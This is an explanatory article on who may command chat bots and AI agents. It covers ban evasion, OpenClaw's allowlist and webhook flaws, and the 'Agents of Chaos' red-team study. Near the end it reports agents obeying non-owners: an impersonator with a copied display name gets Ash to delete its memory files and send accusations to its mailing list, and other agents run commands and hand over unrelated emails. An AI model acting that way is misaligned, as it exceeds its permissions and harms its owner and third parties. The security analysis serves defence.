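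Returning users were recognizable mostly because they went back to the same pages. Their usernames and choice of words also resembled those of the old account. About 32% lasted longer the second time than the first. This group swore a little less than before and picked usernames less like the old ones, but went back to their old pages even more than those who lasted a shorter time. The equivalent for a chat bot would be a new account that is more polite but asks for the same passwords as the old one.

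The researchers also trained a program to recognize evaders. After an account's first three edits, it had an AUC of 0.85, meaning it would rate an evader as more suspicious than an ordinary newcomer 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score rose to 0.90 for distinguishing evaders from other troublemakers among accounts already reported for bad behavior. Predicting at the time of a ban who would come back was harder, with a score of 0.78.

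A bot's owner couldn't let such a program block people by itself. With an AUC of 0.85, it could catch three quarters of evaders while wrongly flagging a fifth of ordinary newcomers. The test data contained about 57 harmless cases for every case of evasion, so at that ratio the program would flag roughly 15 innocent people for each evader it caught. It would also have less text to analyze on a chat bot, because a few short questions are usually shorter than three Wikipedia edits.

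Evidence from other platforms is thinner, and the results vary. In tests for *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Facebook suspended the researchers' automated account three times, and then a fourth attempt to post succeeded. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) reported that TikTok and Instagram detected 48% of accounts advertised for sale, while YouTube and Facebook detected only 5%.

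*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) checked 734,173 X accounts that it had identified as coordinated and found that X had suspended 96.79% of them, compared with 22.0% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. To judge how well blocking worked, we would also need to know how much the accounts had posted before X suspended them, because k depends on that. People who run this many accounts presumably expect to lose most of them.

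### Making accounts dearer or blocks quicker

Phone verification adds the price of a phone number to the cost of a new account. During the study year, the average verification cost $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need identification, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia. Without a label showing where an account was registered, a buyer can choose a country where verification is cheap. The University of Cambridge suggests that platforms could show users such a label, though it adds that many vendors already offer ways around it.

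Refusing numbers with a history of abuse isn't enough either, according to Trend Micro's *SMS PVA*, because the vendors have so many numbers. In February 2026, *Discord Security Update*, a notice on Raider.IO's support site, reported that bots had bypassed phone verification and were messaging members.

The phone number check also turns honest people away. *Discord now requires your personal phone number to use Discord*, one user's complaint on Discord's support site, mentions people who can't afford a number and people who don't want to share theirs.

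Requiring a minimum account age sacrifices almost no privacy. Discord's IDs encode when each account was created, so a program can check the age without collecting anything new. An attacker has to wait or pay more for an older account, which adds $11 at the X prices above. DomainTools warns that sellers leave accounts dormant for months to pass this kind of filter, so the requirement mainly delays attackers who haven't planned ahead. It also turns away beginners who joined Discord that day to get help, who are among the people a help bot is meant to serve.

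Banning an internet address or a device is meant to catch the same person returning with a new account. A bot's owner can't do this from the messages alone, because Discord doesn't reveal the sender's address or device. Some servers instead send new members to an outside service. One such service, AuthenticateMe, advertises more than twenty checks, including the account's age, VPN use (a VPN hides the user's internet address) and the browser's fingerprint, the combination of settings that makes it recognizable.

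Members of such a server have to let a third party inspect their browser before they can ask a bot a question. People who share a computer can look like one person, and a strict rule against VPNs also affects people who use them for ordinary privacy. An address ban can shut out a whole household or, as the student server's owner suspected, a dormitory floor. According to the University of Cambridge page, the vendors who sell verifications also route traffic through mobile networks to disguise its origin.

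Rate limits lower k, the number of attempts Rex gets from each account. If an account may send r messages an hour and the owner takes T hours to notice and block it, k is about r × T. An owner who sleeps for eight hours and allows ten messages an hour gives Rex 80 attempts per account. On Telegram, each attempt then costs him about one cent, well below the five cents it is worth to him. At two messages an hour, he gets 16 attempts at nearly six cents each, which is more than they are worth.

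The limit has a negligible effect on privacy, and its main error is slowing down someone with a long but honest problem. But it applies to each account separately, so Rex could use ten accounts at once and work ten times as fast for the same cost per attempt. A limit on the whole room would prevent that, but it would also let him use up everybody's allowance.

On an invitation-only server, Rex needs a member to let him in, and his money may not help him. If every new member can invite others, one careless invitation lets Rex admit his own further accounts, as in Douceur's vouching problem. A permanent invitation link on a public web page lets anyone join. Letting only long-standing members invite others, and limiting how many times each link works, keeps c high. Moderators who want to hold inviters responsible need a record of who invited whom, which is somewhat intrusive. Requiring invitations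 also keeps out strangers with genuine questions, which may defeat the purpose of a public project's help room.

### Shared lists and server bans on Matrix

No single company issues Matrix accounts. Anyone can run a server, create accounts on it and join public rooms on other servers. Each account's ID ends with the name of its server. Once Rex has a server, he can create more accounts with almost no effort, so blocking them one at a time won't stop him.

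Moderators can ban the whole server from a room instead. Every other server in the room then refuses its messages, and Rex needs a new server name. He may be able to create more names under a domain he already owns, but moderators can ban them all with a wildcard rule, and then he has to buy another domain. This raises c from nearly nothing to the price of a domain and the work of setting it up. The ban also silences everyone else on the server, which harms nobody if Rex runs it for himself. But he can also register on a large public server, and banning that would remove a large part of the room's honest members, so moderators have to deal with his accounts there individually.

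Matrix communities also share bans through policy lists, which are Matrix rooms that hold rules naming users, servers or rooms to ban. Moderation bots such as Mjolnir can subscribe to a list and apply its rules in every room they protect. Sharing bans lowers k. If 50 communities each tolerate five attempts before they block an account, that account can make 250 attempts. If the first community to block it shares the ban at once, the total is closer to five. Moderators also do less work, because the two minutes one person spends blocking the account blocks it in all 50 communities.

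A shared list spreads mistakes as efficiently as correct entries. A wrongly listed person loses access to 50 communities, most of which never saw what happened, and may have to appeal to a list maintainer they have never dealt with. If others can read the list, it is also a public record of accusations, sometimes with reasons. I expect a shared list to be worth these risks mainly for obvious spam, where maintainers rarely disagree, and much less for quarrels between members.

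### Proof of personhood

A personhood credential would tie a block to a person without revealing who the person is. The holder can show that some issuer has checked them and given them only one credential. In 2001, Friedman and Resnick described a version called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary gives each person one identifier per community, so someone expelled from a support group can't rejoin it under another trusted name.

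They also showed how to keep the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. In their analogy, Ana puts a letter containing her new identifier into an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before, then signs the sealed envelope. The carbon paper copies that signature onto the letter. Ana takes the letter out and can now show a certified identifier that the intermediary has never seen. Encryption can do the same electronically.

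In the model, if such credentials keep people from starting over, the mild rule of punishing only recent cheats works again, the average payoff returns almost to 1, and newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment at first. Unlike a fee, the credential doesn't exclude the poor. Ford and Strauss likewise blame online misbehavior on the ease of discarding an identity, rather than on anonymity. They proposed "pseudonym parties," gatherings where each person who attends in person gets one online pseudonym.

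Someone still has to make sure that nobody gets two credentials. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no way to do this and that in practice it requires a manual or in-person check, which is slow and expensive for a large system. The issuer also has to find and revoke lost or stolen credentials. An intermediary that sees a new identifier appear just after Ana's application can guess that it is hers, so privacy is incomplete. People who never wanted to use the bot could also rent out their credentials, which would put a price on c again, though perhaps a high one.

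An owner's block usually lasts until someone removes it, whereas the players in Friedman and Resnick's model forgive a cheat after one round. A person blocked by mistake can now open another account, but if each person had only one credential, they could return only if the owner reconsidered. Once most people have credentials, those without them also come under suspicion, so people may feel forced to get one even if the system is officially optional.

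For a public help bot, requiring a credential seems out of proportion to the harm. It also seems insufficient to protect a bot that can read its owner's passwords, since every person on earth would still have k attempts. A credential could make more sense for a platform, which can spread the cost over many communities and would gain more from stopping fake accounts in bulk.

### Where a block still works

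Most people who annoy a bot aren't trying to make money. Someone who insults it out of boredom gets little from each message, and registering again takes several minutes even if the account is free, so a block will often stop them. When it doesn't, the Wikipedia figures suggest that it may at least stop the abuse for a few days.

Blocking works even better against a malfunctioning bot. Suppose another project's bot answers every message in #help, including the answers from the owner's bot, and the two keep triggering each other. Nobody is trying to get around the block, so the faulty bot will keep using the same account, and one blocklist entry will stop the loop and the charges it causes.

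Blocking known spammers also helps while they keep using the same accounts, particularly when a shared list supplies their names before they arrive. It works less well against a large campaign. CryptoHack, which runs a Discord community of about 5,000 members, reported unwanted direct messages from hundreds of accounts to almost everyone online. An owner who blocked those accounts one by one would have spent hours blocking the senders of messages that had already arrived. In a shared room, when only the bot blocks a person, that person's messages also stay where the model may still read them.

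### New accounts and sender allowlists

With a sender allowlist, the number of accounts Rex can open hardly matters, because the program refuses any ID that the owner hasn't approved. In the model, k is zero, so a new account isn't worth buying at any price c. The owner doesn't have to notice Rex or spend two minutes on him.

This holds only where the list applies. In a room that accepts every sender, such as #ask-the-bot in the earlier configuration, a new account works as well as an old one. The same is true if the allowlist names a role that newcomers can give themselves. After the spam on its server, Raider.IO had members react to a post to regain their permissions. If a bot's allowlist relied on a role given out that way, Rex could get on the list with one click.

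Pairing also keeps Rex out, as long as the owner checks whose code it is before approving it. Rex can still use several accounts to fill the short queue of requests, but the owner can then add a colleague's ID to the list by hand. To get past the list, Rex would have to impersonate someone on it or take over that person's account.

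## Can an outsider pass as someone on the allowlist?

Suppose the allowlist has one entry, for Marta. How easily an outsider can pass as her depends largely on which identifier the owner typed, because a platform gives each account several and some are easy to imitate. The table is based on the platforms' own documentation.

| Platform | Identifier | Unique? | Can its holder change it? | Can someone else have it later? |
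|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | User ID | Yes | No | No |
| Discord | Username | At any one time | Yes | Possibly, once its holder drops it |
| Discord | Display name | No | Yes | Anyone can copy it |
| Slack | User ID | Within a workspace | No | No |
| Slack | Display name | No | Usually | Anyone can copy it |
| Telegram | Numeric user ID | Yes | No | No |
| Telegram | @username | At any one time | Yes | Yes |
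| Matrix | Full user ID, including the server | Yes | No | Possibly, if the server's domain changes hands |
| Matrix | Display name | No | Yes | Anyone can copy it |
| Microsoft Teams | Directory object ID | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft Teams | Sign-in name | At any one time | An administrator can | Yes |
| WhatsApp | Phone number | At any one time | Yes | Yes |
| Email | Sender's address | At any one time | No, but others can forge it | Yes, at some providers |

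Usernames cause more trouble than display names because they look like IDs. Only one Telegram account can hold @marta at a time, but if Marta gives the name up, a stranger can claim it. Microsoft's developer documentation warns against using email addresses or sign-in names to decide who gets access, because administrators, and sometimes users, can change them.

Even a permanent ID may not be enough to identify an account. A Slack user ID is unique only within its workspace, so Slack advises developers to store it with the workspace's ID. On Matrix, @marta:example.org and @marta:example.net are separate accounts on separate servers and may belong to different people.

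Email is the weakest of these, because the sender's software fills in the "From" line. The receiving mail server can check whether the domain in that line authorized the message, and a bot that takes instructions by email should accept only messages that pass. But the check verifies only the domain, not the person who sent the message.

### The study of 470 advisories

The platforms' documentation explains all this, but many of OpenClaw's connections compared names anyway. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu of Texas A&M University studied 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. They sorted the advisories by the part of the program at fault, mapped those parts to the stages of an attack, and compared the code before and after the fix for a selection of flaws.

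Of the 470 advisories, 119 concern the connections to chat platforms, nearly as many as the 121 for the gateway's own network interface. OpenClaw had 15 such connections, each with its own code for checking the allowlist and verifying that messages came from the platform. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the large number of flaws to the number of connections and to the recurring use of identity fields that users can change.

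The evidence for that cause comes from a detailed reading of a smaller group of 35 advisories. Of these, 13 involve list checks on changeable names, 10 involve unverified webhooks (web addresses to which a platform delivers messages), and 12 involve connections that leaked credentials or let outside content into the agent. The paper's February snapshot of 190 advisories also contains 35 chat advisories, so the detailed reading seems to predate the other 84 chat advisories, which the paper doesn't break down. Names account for 37% of the 35, but their share of all 119 could be higher or lower.

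Advisories also count reported flaws, not attacks, and people report flaws where they have looked for them. AISLE, a security company that ranks itself first in OpenClaw disclosures, found the faulty allowlists for Nextcloud Talk and Twitch, among others. Most of the flaws it found let callers without permission pass as authorized.

### How a copied name passed the check

Nextcloud Talk is the chat service in Nextcloud, an open-source suite for file sharing and office work. It gives each user a permanent ID and a display name that the user may change at any time. Before the fix for GHSA-r5h9, OpenClaw's check for Nextcloud Talk amounted to this:

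```
if the sender's ID is on the list, accept
if the sender's display name is on the list, accept
otherwise, refuse
```

An owner who wrote `marta` on the list probably meant the account with that ID. But anyone who set their display name to "marta" met the condition in the second line.

The developers added that line deliberately so that owners could type names instead of IDs. The function also reported whether it had matched the sender by ID or by name. The tests passed because they checked that name matching worked. A more useful test would have checked that the program refused a second account with Marta's display name.

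To fix this, the developers deleted the second line, stopped passing the display name to the function, and removed "name" from the results it could return. OpenClaw is written in TypeScript, so the compiler would have flagged any code that still relied on a name match before the program was run.

The Telegram connection had nearly the same fault (GHSA-mj5r), but with @usernames instead of display names. One of its tests passed only if the program accepted a group message from a sender whom the owner had listed by username. When the developers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test's expected result and changed its title to state that the list requires numeric IDs.

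The serious problem with the old Telegram check was that an owner could list a trusted contact by username and, after the contact gave it up, unknowingly grant access to whoever claimed it next. Suwansathit and colleagues object that the check also ignored capital letters, so that an entry for "alice" would match @ALICE, but that seems harmless because Telegram itself treats the two as the same username.

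Deleting the username check alone would have locked out everyone listed by username, so OpenClaw added a repair command that looks up each username on Telegram and replaces it with the account's numeric ID. But the lookup finds only the account that holds the username that day. If Marta gave hers up a year ago, the repair could permanently add a stranger's ID to the list. Owners who use the command should confirm the new IDs with the people they meant to list.

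### Names that collide

The study reduces the problem to whether the platform assigned an identifier permanently or the user can change it. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, a single shared function built around that question would have prevented all 13 flaws. Two of the flaws suggest that developers also need to ask whether the identifier is unique.

On Discord, OpenClaw compared simplified forms of names, called slugs. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) explains that different users' names could produce the same slug, so the wrong person could match an allowlist entry by accident. For example, if the simplification turned dots and spaces into hyphens, "marta.k" and "marta k" would both become "marta-k".

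The Matrix connection made the familiar mistake of accepting a match on the display name. OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026) adds that it also compared the first part of the user ID without checking the server. If the owner listed "marta", meaning the account at example.org, an account called @marta on any other server also matched. Users can't change that part of the ID after registering, but someone with their own Matrix server can register any name there, so it is about as easy to copy as a display name. Version 2026.2.2 fixed both faults.

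### The same mistake after the fixes

OpenClaw's developers fixed these connections one at a time and not always in the same way. They removed name matching on Telegram and Nextcloud Talk but kept it on Discord for compatibility. According to Positive Technologies, version 2026.2.22 used an account's ID if it could find one for the listed name, and OpenClaw's security audit command began to warn owners about entries that used names. By the middle of the year, Discord and Matrix each had a second advisory about names, and Slack had one as well.

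| Connection | Advisory | What the check could match | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | CVE-2026-28471 | Display name, or a user ID without its server | 2026.2.2 |
| Discord | GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4 | Simplified name | 2026.2.22 |
| Slack | CVE-2026-53823 | Display name | 2026.5.3 |
| Discord | CVE-2026-53849 | Display name | 2026.5.7 |
| Matrix | CVE-2026-53811 | Display name | 2026.5.7 |

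Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49027 · Openclaw · Openclaw* (2026) dates the Slack flaw to June 12, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD (2026)) received the second Discord flaw on June 16. Judging by the version numbers, fixes seem to have been available about a month earlier, so owners who update promptly probably had them before the details became public.

IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) credits the discovery to Philip Garabandic, a security engineer. His analysis appeared on InfosecWriteups, a site where researchers publish their findings, and VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* summarizes it. The tool he used, agentgg, turns earlier advisories into searches for the same pattern elsewhere in the code. One search flagged the connections for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Microsoft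 Teams and Zalo, a messaging app from Vietnam. The other searches found nothing. The result suggests developers could have caught all five flaws much earlier by searching the whole program when they fixed the Telegram connection.

#### A name that becomes an ID

VPNCentral locates the mistake in what the program does when it starts, before any message arrives:

```
at startup: for each name on the list, find an account with that name and save its ID
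for each message: if the sender's ID is among the saved IDs, accept
```

The second line is correct. A developer who reviewed only the check on incoming messages would see a comparison of stable IDs and approve it. But if Rex was using Marta's name when the program started, the lookup could save his ID as hers. He could then change his name back and keep his access, and the logs would show an ordinary match by ID. Marta might find that the bot no longer answered her.

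The February change to Discord looked up an ID for each listed name, so it also depended on who held the name at the time. The later Discord advisory doesn't say whether that code was at fault. But a list built this way still has the original weakness, even though it appears to contain only IDs.

Accounts of the Slack flaw differ. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823*, the program checked the sender's current display name against the list each time a message arrived. If so, Rex would lose access as soon as he changed his name back. The project's wording, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), fits either explanation, because it mentions only a match "through mutable display metadata." The immediate remedy was the same in both cases, and OSV recommends that anyone who hasn't installed the fix use stable Slack user IDs.

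On Zalo, according to an advisory cited by VPNCentral, the program matched groups by their changeable names instead of their permanent IDs, so outsiders could reach the agent through a group with an allowed name. Room allowlists need stable IDs as much as sender allowlists do.

#### How serious were these flaws?

IANS calls the five flaws critical, but the published scores rate them high, one step below critical, which starts at 9.0. Positive Technologies gives the Slack flaw 8.1, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) gives the second Matrix flaw 8.8. Neither IANS nor VPNCentral describes a real victim.

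The scores are hard to compare across the year. The ratings that OSV lists for the first Matrix flaw work out to 5.3 on the same scale, although an outsider could get in by much the same means. The first rating is based on an intruder who could read a little data and change nothing, while the second is based on serious harm to the data and to the bot's operation. For a bot that can run commands, the second seems closer to the truth. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a copy of the second Discord advisory, the intruder gained agent access meant for someone else. The harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do, which differs between installations.

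#### One shared check

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that every connection use the same security code, and VPNCentral reaches the same conclusion. The repeated mistakes in separate connections are good evidence for this. OpenClaw's experimental shared code for admission decisions partly does this, but each plugin still supplies the sender's ID. If a plugin supplied a display name as the ID, an outsider could change their display name to match an allowlist entry and get in, even if the shared code compared IDs perfectly.

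### What OpenClaw accepts now

IANS says that the fixes enforce matching by ID, but this is only the default, and owners can change it. According to OpenClaw's current Discord documentation, direct name matching is off unless the owner turns on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`, a "break-glass" (emergency) setting. SecureLayer7 reports the same setting and default for Slack.

OpenClaw's Discord user lists still support names. The program looks up name entries and keeps the results until the owner next changes the access policy. The documentation is unclear about how much of this happens when the dangerous setting is off. An owner can avoid this uncertainty by listing only numeric IDs, since the program then has no names to look up.

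OpenClaw lets owners identify a room by ID or name, and a server by ID or a simplified name, though it recommends the ID for servers. Matching rooms by name is less risky than matching people by name, since ordinary members usually can't rename a room. But Discord server names aren't unique. If the bot's settings let strangers add it to their own servers, the owner should identify the permitted server by ID so a server with a similar name can't match the entry.

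Updating the program won't correct a wrong ID that an owner saved in the configuration while running an older version. Owners who once listed people by name should compare the saved IDs with the accounts those people use, and check old logs for unfamiliar IDs under familiar names.

### When the program checks no ID at all

In September 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) reported that OpenClaw's Slack connection failed to enforce sender allowlists in group direct messages. Anyone in such a conversation could start the agent and reach the tools and data meant for permitted users. They didn't need to copy a permitted user's name, and identifying senders by ID instead of name wouldn't have stopped them. Version 2026.8.1 fixed the flaw, which OffSeq rates 8.7 (high severity).

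The flaw resembles the one that let Discord slash commands skip the room list. An owner can test for such gaps by messaging the bot from an unlisted account in every kind of conversation the platform offers.

### Messages the platform never sent

An admission check also depends on the ID on a message having come from the platform. Discord bots usually connect to Discord themselves and receive messages over that connection, so those IDs are fairly safe to trust. With a webhook, the platform sends each message as a request to a web address on the owner's server. Anyone who learns the address can also send requests there, with any sender ID they choose. IDs aren't secret, so a forged request could carry Marta's real one and pass the allowlist.

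Platforms authenticate the requests they send to a bot so that an outsider can't pass as someone on the allowlist. In one common method, HMAC-SHA256, the platform and the bot's program share a secret. The platform uses the secret to calculate a code from the exact contents of each request and sends the code with the request. The program repeats the calculation and refuses the request if the codes differ. Someone without the secret can't produce the right code, and if even one character of the message is changed, the old code no longer matches.

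An eavesdropper could still record a genuine request and send it again. Slack therefore includes the time in the calculation and tells developers to reject requests more than five minutes old.

The ten webhook advisories in the close reading concern Slack, Discord, Matrix, and the telephone services Twilio and Telnyx, among others. The Telnyx connection lacked verification, and the Telegram one skipped it when it should not have. For Twilio, the developers deliberately exempted requests from verification if they appeared to come from the same computer as the bot, which is convenient during testing. In ordinary use, however, many owners run another program that receives internet traffic and passes it to the bot, which makes every request, including a stranger's, appear to come from the bot's computer.

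OpenClaw's documentation had described the Twilio exception as "less secure". Suwansathit and colleagues think this understated the problem, and they are right, because the check accepted every forged request in a common setup. GitLab lists the flaw as a bypass in the voice-call extension that could admit unauthenticated requests. The fix removed the exception. According to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw vulnerabilities exposed by AI-powered code scanner*, other researchers confirmed with a working demonstration that a webhook without proper verification accepted forged requests.

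Suwansathit and colleagues recommend HMAC-SHA256 for all webhooks, but the program has to use whatever method the platform provides. Discord signs its webhook requests with a private key, and the program verifies them with a public key. Telegram can include a secret token the owner chose. A single HMAC check for every platform would refuse genuine messages from some of them, and the developer might then be tempted to turn it off.

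### Phone numbers that change hands

A WhatsApp allowlist is usually a list of phone numbers. If Marta is on the list and cancels her phone contract, her carrier may give her number to a new customer, who can open a WhatsApp account with it. Unless the bot's owner has removed the number, the bot will accept that person as Marta. The new customer hasn't forged anything and may not know the bot exists.

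Lee and Narayanan (2021), in *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers in the United States*, sampled 259 phone numbers that two large carriers were offering to new customers. Of these, 171 were still tied to existing accounts at popular websites, and 100 were linked to login details that had leaked online. They also monitored 200 recycled numbers for a week and found that 19 were still receiving private or security-related calls and messages meant for someone else.

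The researchers didn't study chat bots, and the chance that a random new customer inherits a number on some bot's allowlist must be tiny. The greater danger is that someone takes such a number deliberately. The carriers' websites let customers see numbers before taking one, so a person who wanted a particular number could watch for it to become available.

Waiting periods don't remove the risk. American carriers must keep a disconnected number out of use for at least 45 days, which is long enough for many callers to notice, but a forgotten allowlist entry lasts much longer. WhatsApp treats a number as recycled if its account has been inactive for 45 days and somebody then activates it on a different phone. WhatsApp then deletes the old account's profile data, but the number stays on the bot's own allowlist.

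Since late 2021, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American carriers, has also offered a database where callers can check whether a number has been permanently disconnected since a given date. It is meant for companies with long contact lists. The owner of a bot with eight permitted users can instead ask them twice a year whether their numbers have changed.

Recycled phone numbers can be a problem on Telegram too, even though its numeric user IDs never pass to a different account. People normally log in with a code sent to their phone number. If Marta gives up her number without updating her account, its next holder may be able to log in as her, unless she has set an additional password. The new holder would then be using the same account, with the numeric ID that the owner put on the allowlist.

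### Stolen and sold accounts

A stable ID identifies an account, so it stays the same when a thief logs in. In June 2022, someone took over the Discord account of a community manager for Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of digital artworks that people trade as crypto tokens. The thief used the account to post fraudulent links in the project's servers. Yuga Labs, the company behind the collection, put the losses at about 200 ether, then worth roughly $360,000.

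The thief wanted the members' tokens, and no AI agent was involved. But a bot that accepted the community manager by ID would also have accepted the thief, and so would a bot that accepted staff by role, because the role belongs to the account.

Some of the defenses against new accounts work poorly against stolen ones. A stolen account may be years old and belong to the right servers, and its past messages probably look normal. It has already passed any check on newcomers. The price of a new account has little to do with how hard the attack is, because only a few particular accounts are on the allowlist. The attacker has to target the owner of one of them or get lucky with accounts stolen in bulk.

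Sold accounts raise the same difficulty, but with the seller's cooperation. A moderator who loses interest in a project could sell an account that still has the moderator role, and a bot that admits moderators would accept the buyer. Most accounts for sale won't be on anyone's allowlist, so owners have more reason to worry about permitted users who have left the project and no longer care what happens to their accounts.

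An outsider can also take control of the bot's own account. Some advisories in the Texas A&M study concern secrets in log files, including the tokens that Telegram bots use in place of passwords. Anyone who reads such a token can send messages as the bot, and colleagues who trust the bot may follow a link or send a file. An owner who finds a token in a log should have Telegram issue a new one, since deleting the log doesn't cancel the old token.

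Two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in, makes accounts harder to steal. An authenticator app or a physical security key is safer than a text message, because someone else can take control of a phone number. The bot's owner usually can't see whether Marta has turned two-factor authentication on. It also doesn't help if malicious software copies an open session from her computer, because that session is already logged in.

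If Marta's account starts making strange requests, the owner should remove its ID from the allowlist straight away and stop any task it has started. Sending the account a new pairing code won't prove that Marta is using it, because whoever controls the account will receive the code. The owner needs to reach Marta some other way, preferably by calling a number that she gave them in person.

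## Should the program or the model check who is speaking?

An owner who wants a bot to take orders only from Marta can put Marta's ID on the sender allowlist or write "Obey only Marta" in the bot's instructions. With the allowlist, the program doesn't start the model on other people's messages. With the instruction, the program starts the model on every message. The model reads the rule and the message together as text, and must work out whether the sender is Marta and whether the rule covers the request.

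If the program checks who is speaking, the result is the same every time, but it doesn't depend on what the sender requests. The model can take the request into account, but its answer may change with the sender's wording and the rest of the context.

### Six agents in a shared lab

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to try to break six OpenClaw agents over two weeks in February. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) shared a Discord server and ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Doug and Mira shared a second server and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who controlled its permissions, but other people ("non-owners") could also write to it.

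Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had an email account, long-term memory and 20 GB of storage. The agents could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also edit their own instruction files.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues don't say which settings controlled who could message the agents. But people who didn't own any of the agents could trigger them by writing on Discord, so any sender allowlist in use must have included those people or accepted everyone. A later version of the paper adds that the setup didn't follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. Bau Lab, the lab behind the study, also keeps a public page of proposed corrections called *Suggestions*, which draws on the Discord and OpenClaw logs and has a label for claims that the logs contradict.

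### The owner's name in a new room

In Case 8, a non-owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the non-owner to its owner, Chris. The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same room. Ash refused again because the user ID was still the same.

The impostor then opened a new private room with Ash, still using Chris's name, and this time Ash accepted them as its owner. Ash complied with requests to shut down the system and to delete the files that held its memory, character and tool settings. The impostor also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access. Bau Lab's *Memory Dashboard* (2026) shows two complete rewrites of Ash's memory file in the attack session, ten minutes apart. The agent still went by "Amber" after the second rewrite and became Ash again only in a separate recovery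 session. The dashboard dates the attack to February 11, a day later than the date on the paper's log label.

In the first room, the context included earlier messages from the same account, so the same ID appeared under two names. The new room started without those messages or any record of the suspicious requests. According to Shapira and colleagues, Ash relied mainly on the display name and the tone of the conversation.

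Ash also lost its history in a more ordinary conversation. Aditya, one of the researchers, moved from a shared room to a private one and asked whether Ash remembered their earlier exchange. Ash replied that it kept only what was in its memory files. Aditya pasted in a transcript and Ash accepted it as the record, though an impostor could paste in an edited transcript.

Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found this method. After the two weeks ended, Natalie Shapira used it to pose as Chris and report an invented emergency. Ash then emailed accusations against a named person to its full mailing list and to others outside it.

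A sender allowlist containing only Chris's ID would have blocked the impostor in both rooms if the program compared IDs rather than names. A room allowlist containing only the existing rooms would have blocked messages from the new one. Pairing might not have helped, because the label in the log, #ash-chris-h, looks like the name of a room on the server rather than a direct message.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting Chris's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions along with his name. The model could then check the sender's ID against it, even in a new room. They consider this a partial remedy because it relies on Discord's IDs, and an agent that works across several platforms may not have an equally stable identifier on each.

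The remedy has another weakness in a setup like this one. Ash could edit its own instructions, so someone who deceived it once could get it to replace Chris's ID with their own. The ID would be safer in a file that the agent can't change. Better still, the program could compare the IDs itself and mark each message as coming from the owner or from someone else. The model might still obey the wrong person, but it would no longer have to work out who was speaking.

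### Requests from people who weren't the owner

Non-owners often got agents to comply without impersonating the owner. In Case 2, Natalie asked the agents Doug and Mira to list directories, create and transfer files, and run other commands on their machines, without involving their owner, Andy. They complied with most of these requests. Some of the non-owners in this case had no connection to the lab, and no owner had introduced them to the agents.

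Aditya got more information from Ash by complaining. He told it on Discord that his emails kept going missing, rejected the solutions it offered and accused it of disrespecting his privacy. Later that morning he claimed to be running late and asked for a list of all recent emails so he could pick out his own. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the text, it sent the contents of nine emails unrelated to him.

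Each request could pass for help with a technical fault. According to Shapira and colleagues, the agents carried out tasks for anyone as long as the request didn't look harmful. For a mailbox, whether the person has any right to ask matters more than whether the request looks harmful.

The agents also applied their own test unevenly. When Natalie separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although both had the same model and owner. In another case, Doug became suspicious of Aditya and refused to arrange a meeting with Andy, but revealed Andy's private email address in the process.

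### An agent that couldn't stop replying

Even when a model decides to stop dealing with someone, it may have no way to do so. In Case 7, Ash had published a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, demanded amends, rejected each offer as too small, and finally told Ash to leave the server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied again whenever another person addressed it.

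Ash couldn't filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. The program kept running the model on new messages, and the model kept answering, at the owner's expense. Shapira and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly calibrated agent would fail here without an explicit way to opt out.

The model could have a tool that lets it ask the program to ignore one account for a limited time, with the program notifying the owner. This would be safer than a tool that mutes whole rooms. Alex was pressing Ash to stop serving everybody, and a tool like that would have let him succeed. The tool also shouldn't be able to add anyone to an allowlist. Chris ended the episode with one message telling Ash that the server was its own, and Ash agreed to stay.

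### How much a single case can prove

Shapira and colleagues looked for counterexamples and didn't try to estimate failure rates. One successful impersonation shows that a model's check can fail in a realistic setting, but it doesn't show how often, particularly because the researchers didn't document every failed attempt.

The cases also provide no basis for ranking the models. The agents on Kimi K2.5 and those on Claude Opus 4.6 had different owners and faced different requests, so the model is only one possible reason for any difference. The cases don't test how well a sender allowlist would have worked either, since non-owners were supposed to be able to talk to the agents.

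### Checking each action outside the agent

An allowlist that admits only the owner would have made the lab's agents useless to everyone else. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) proposes a system that lets other people talk to an agent but checks who is asking each time the agent uses a tool. The system runs on a separate machine, and the agent can't read or change its rules.

In aiAuthZ, each user has a secret key, and the user's software signs every message with HMAC-SHA256, which many platforms use for webhooks. The signature covers the user's ID, the conversation, a hash of the text, the time and a number that works only once. By default, aiAuthZ rejects a message whose timestamp is more than five minutes off, and it ties each conversation to the first user it verifies there.

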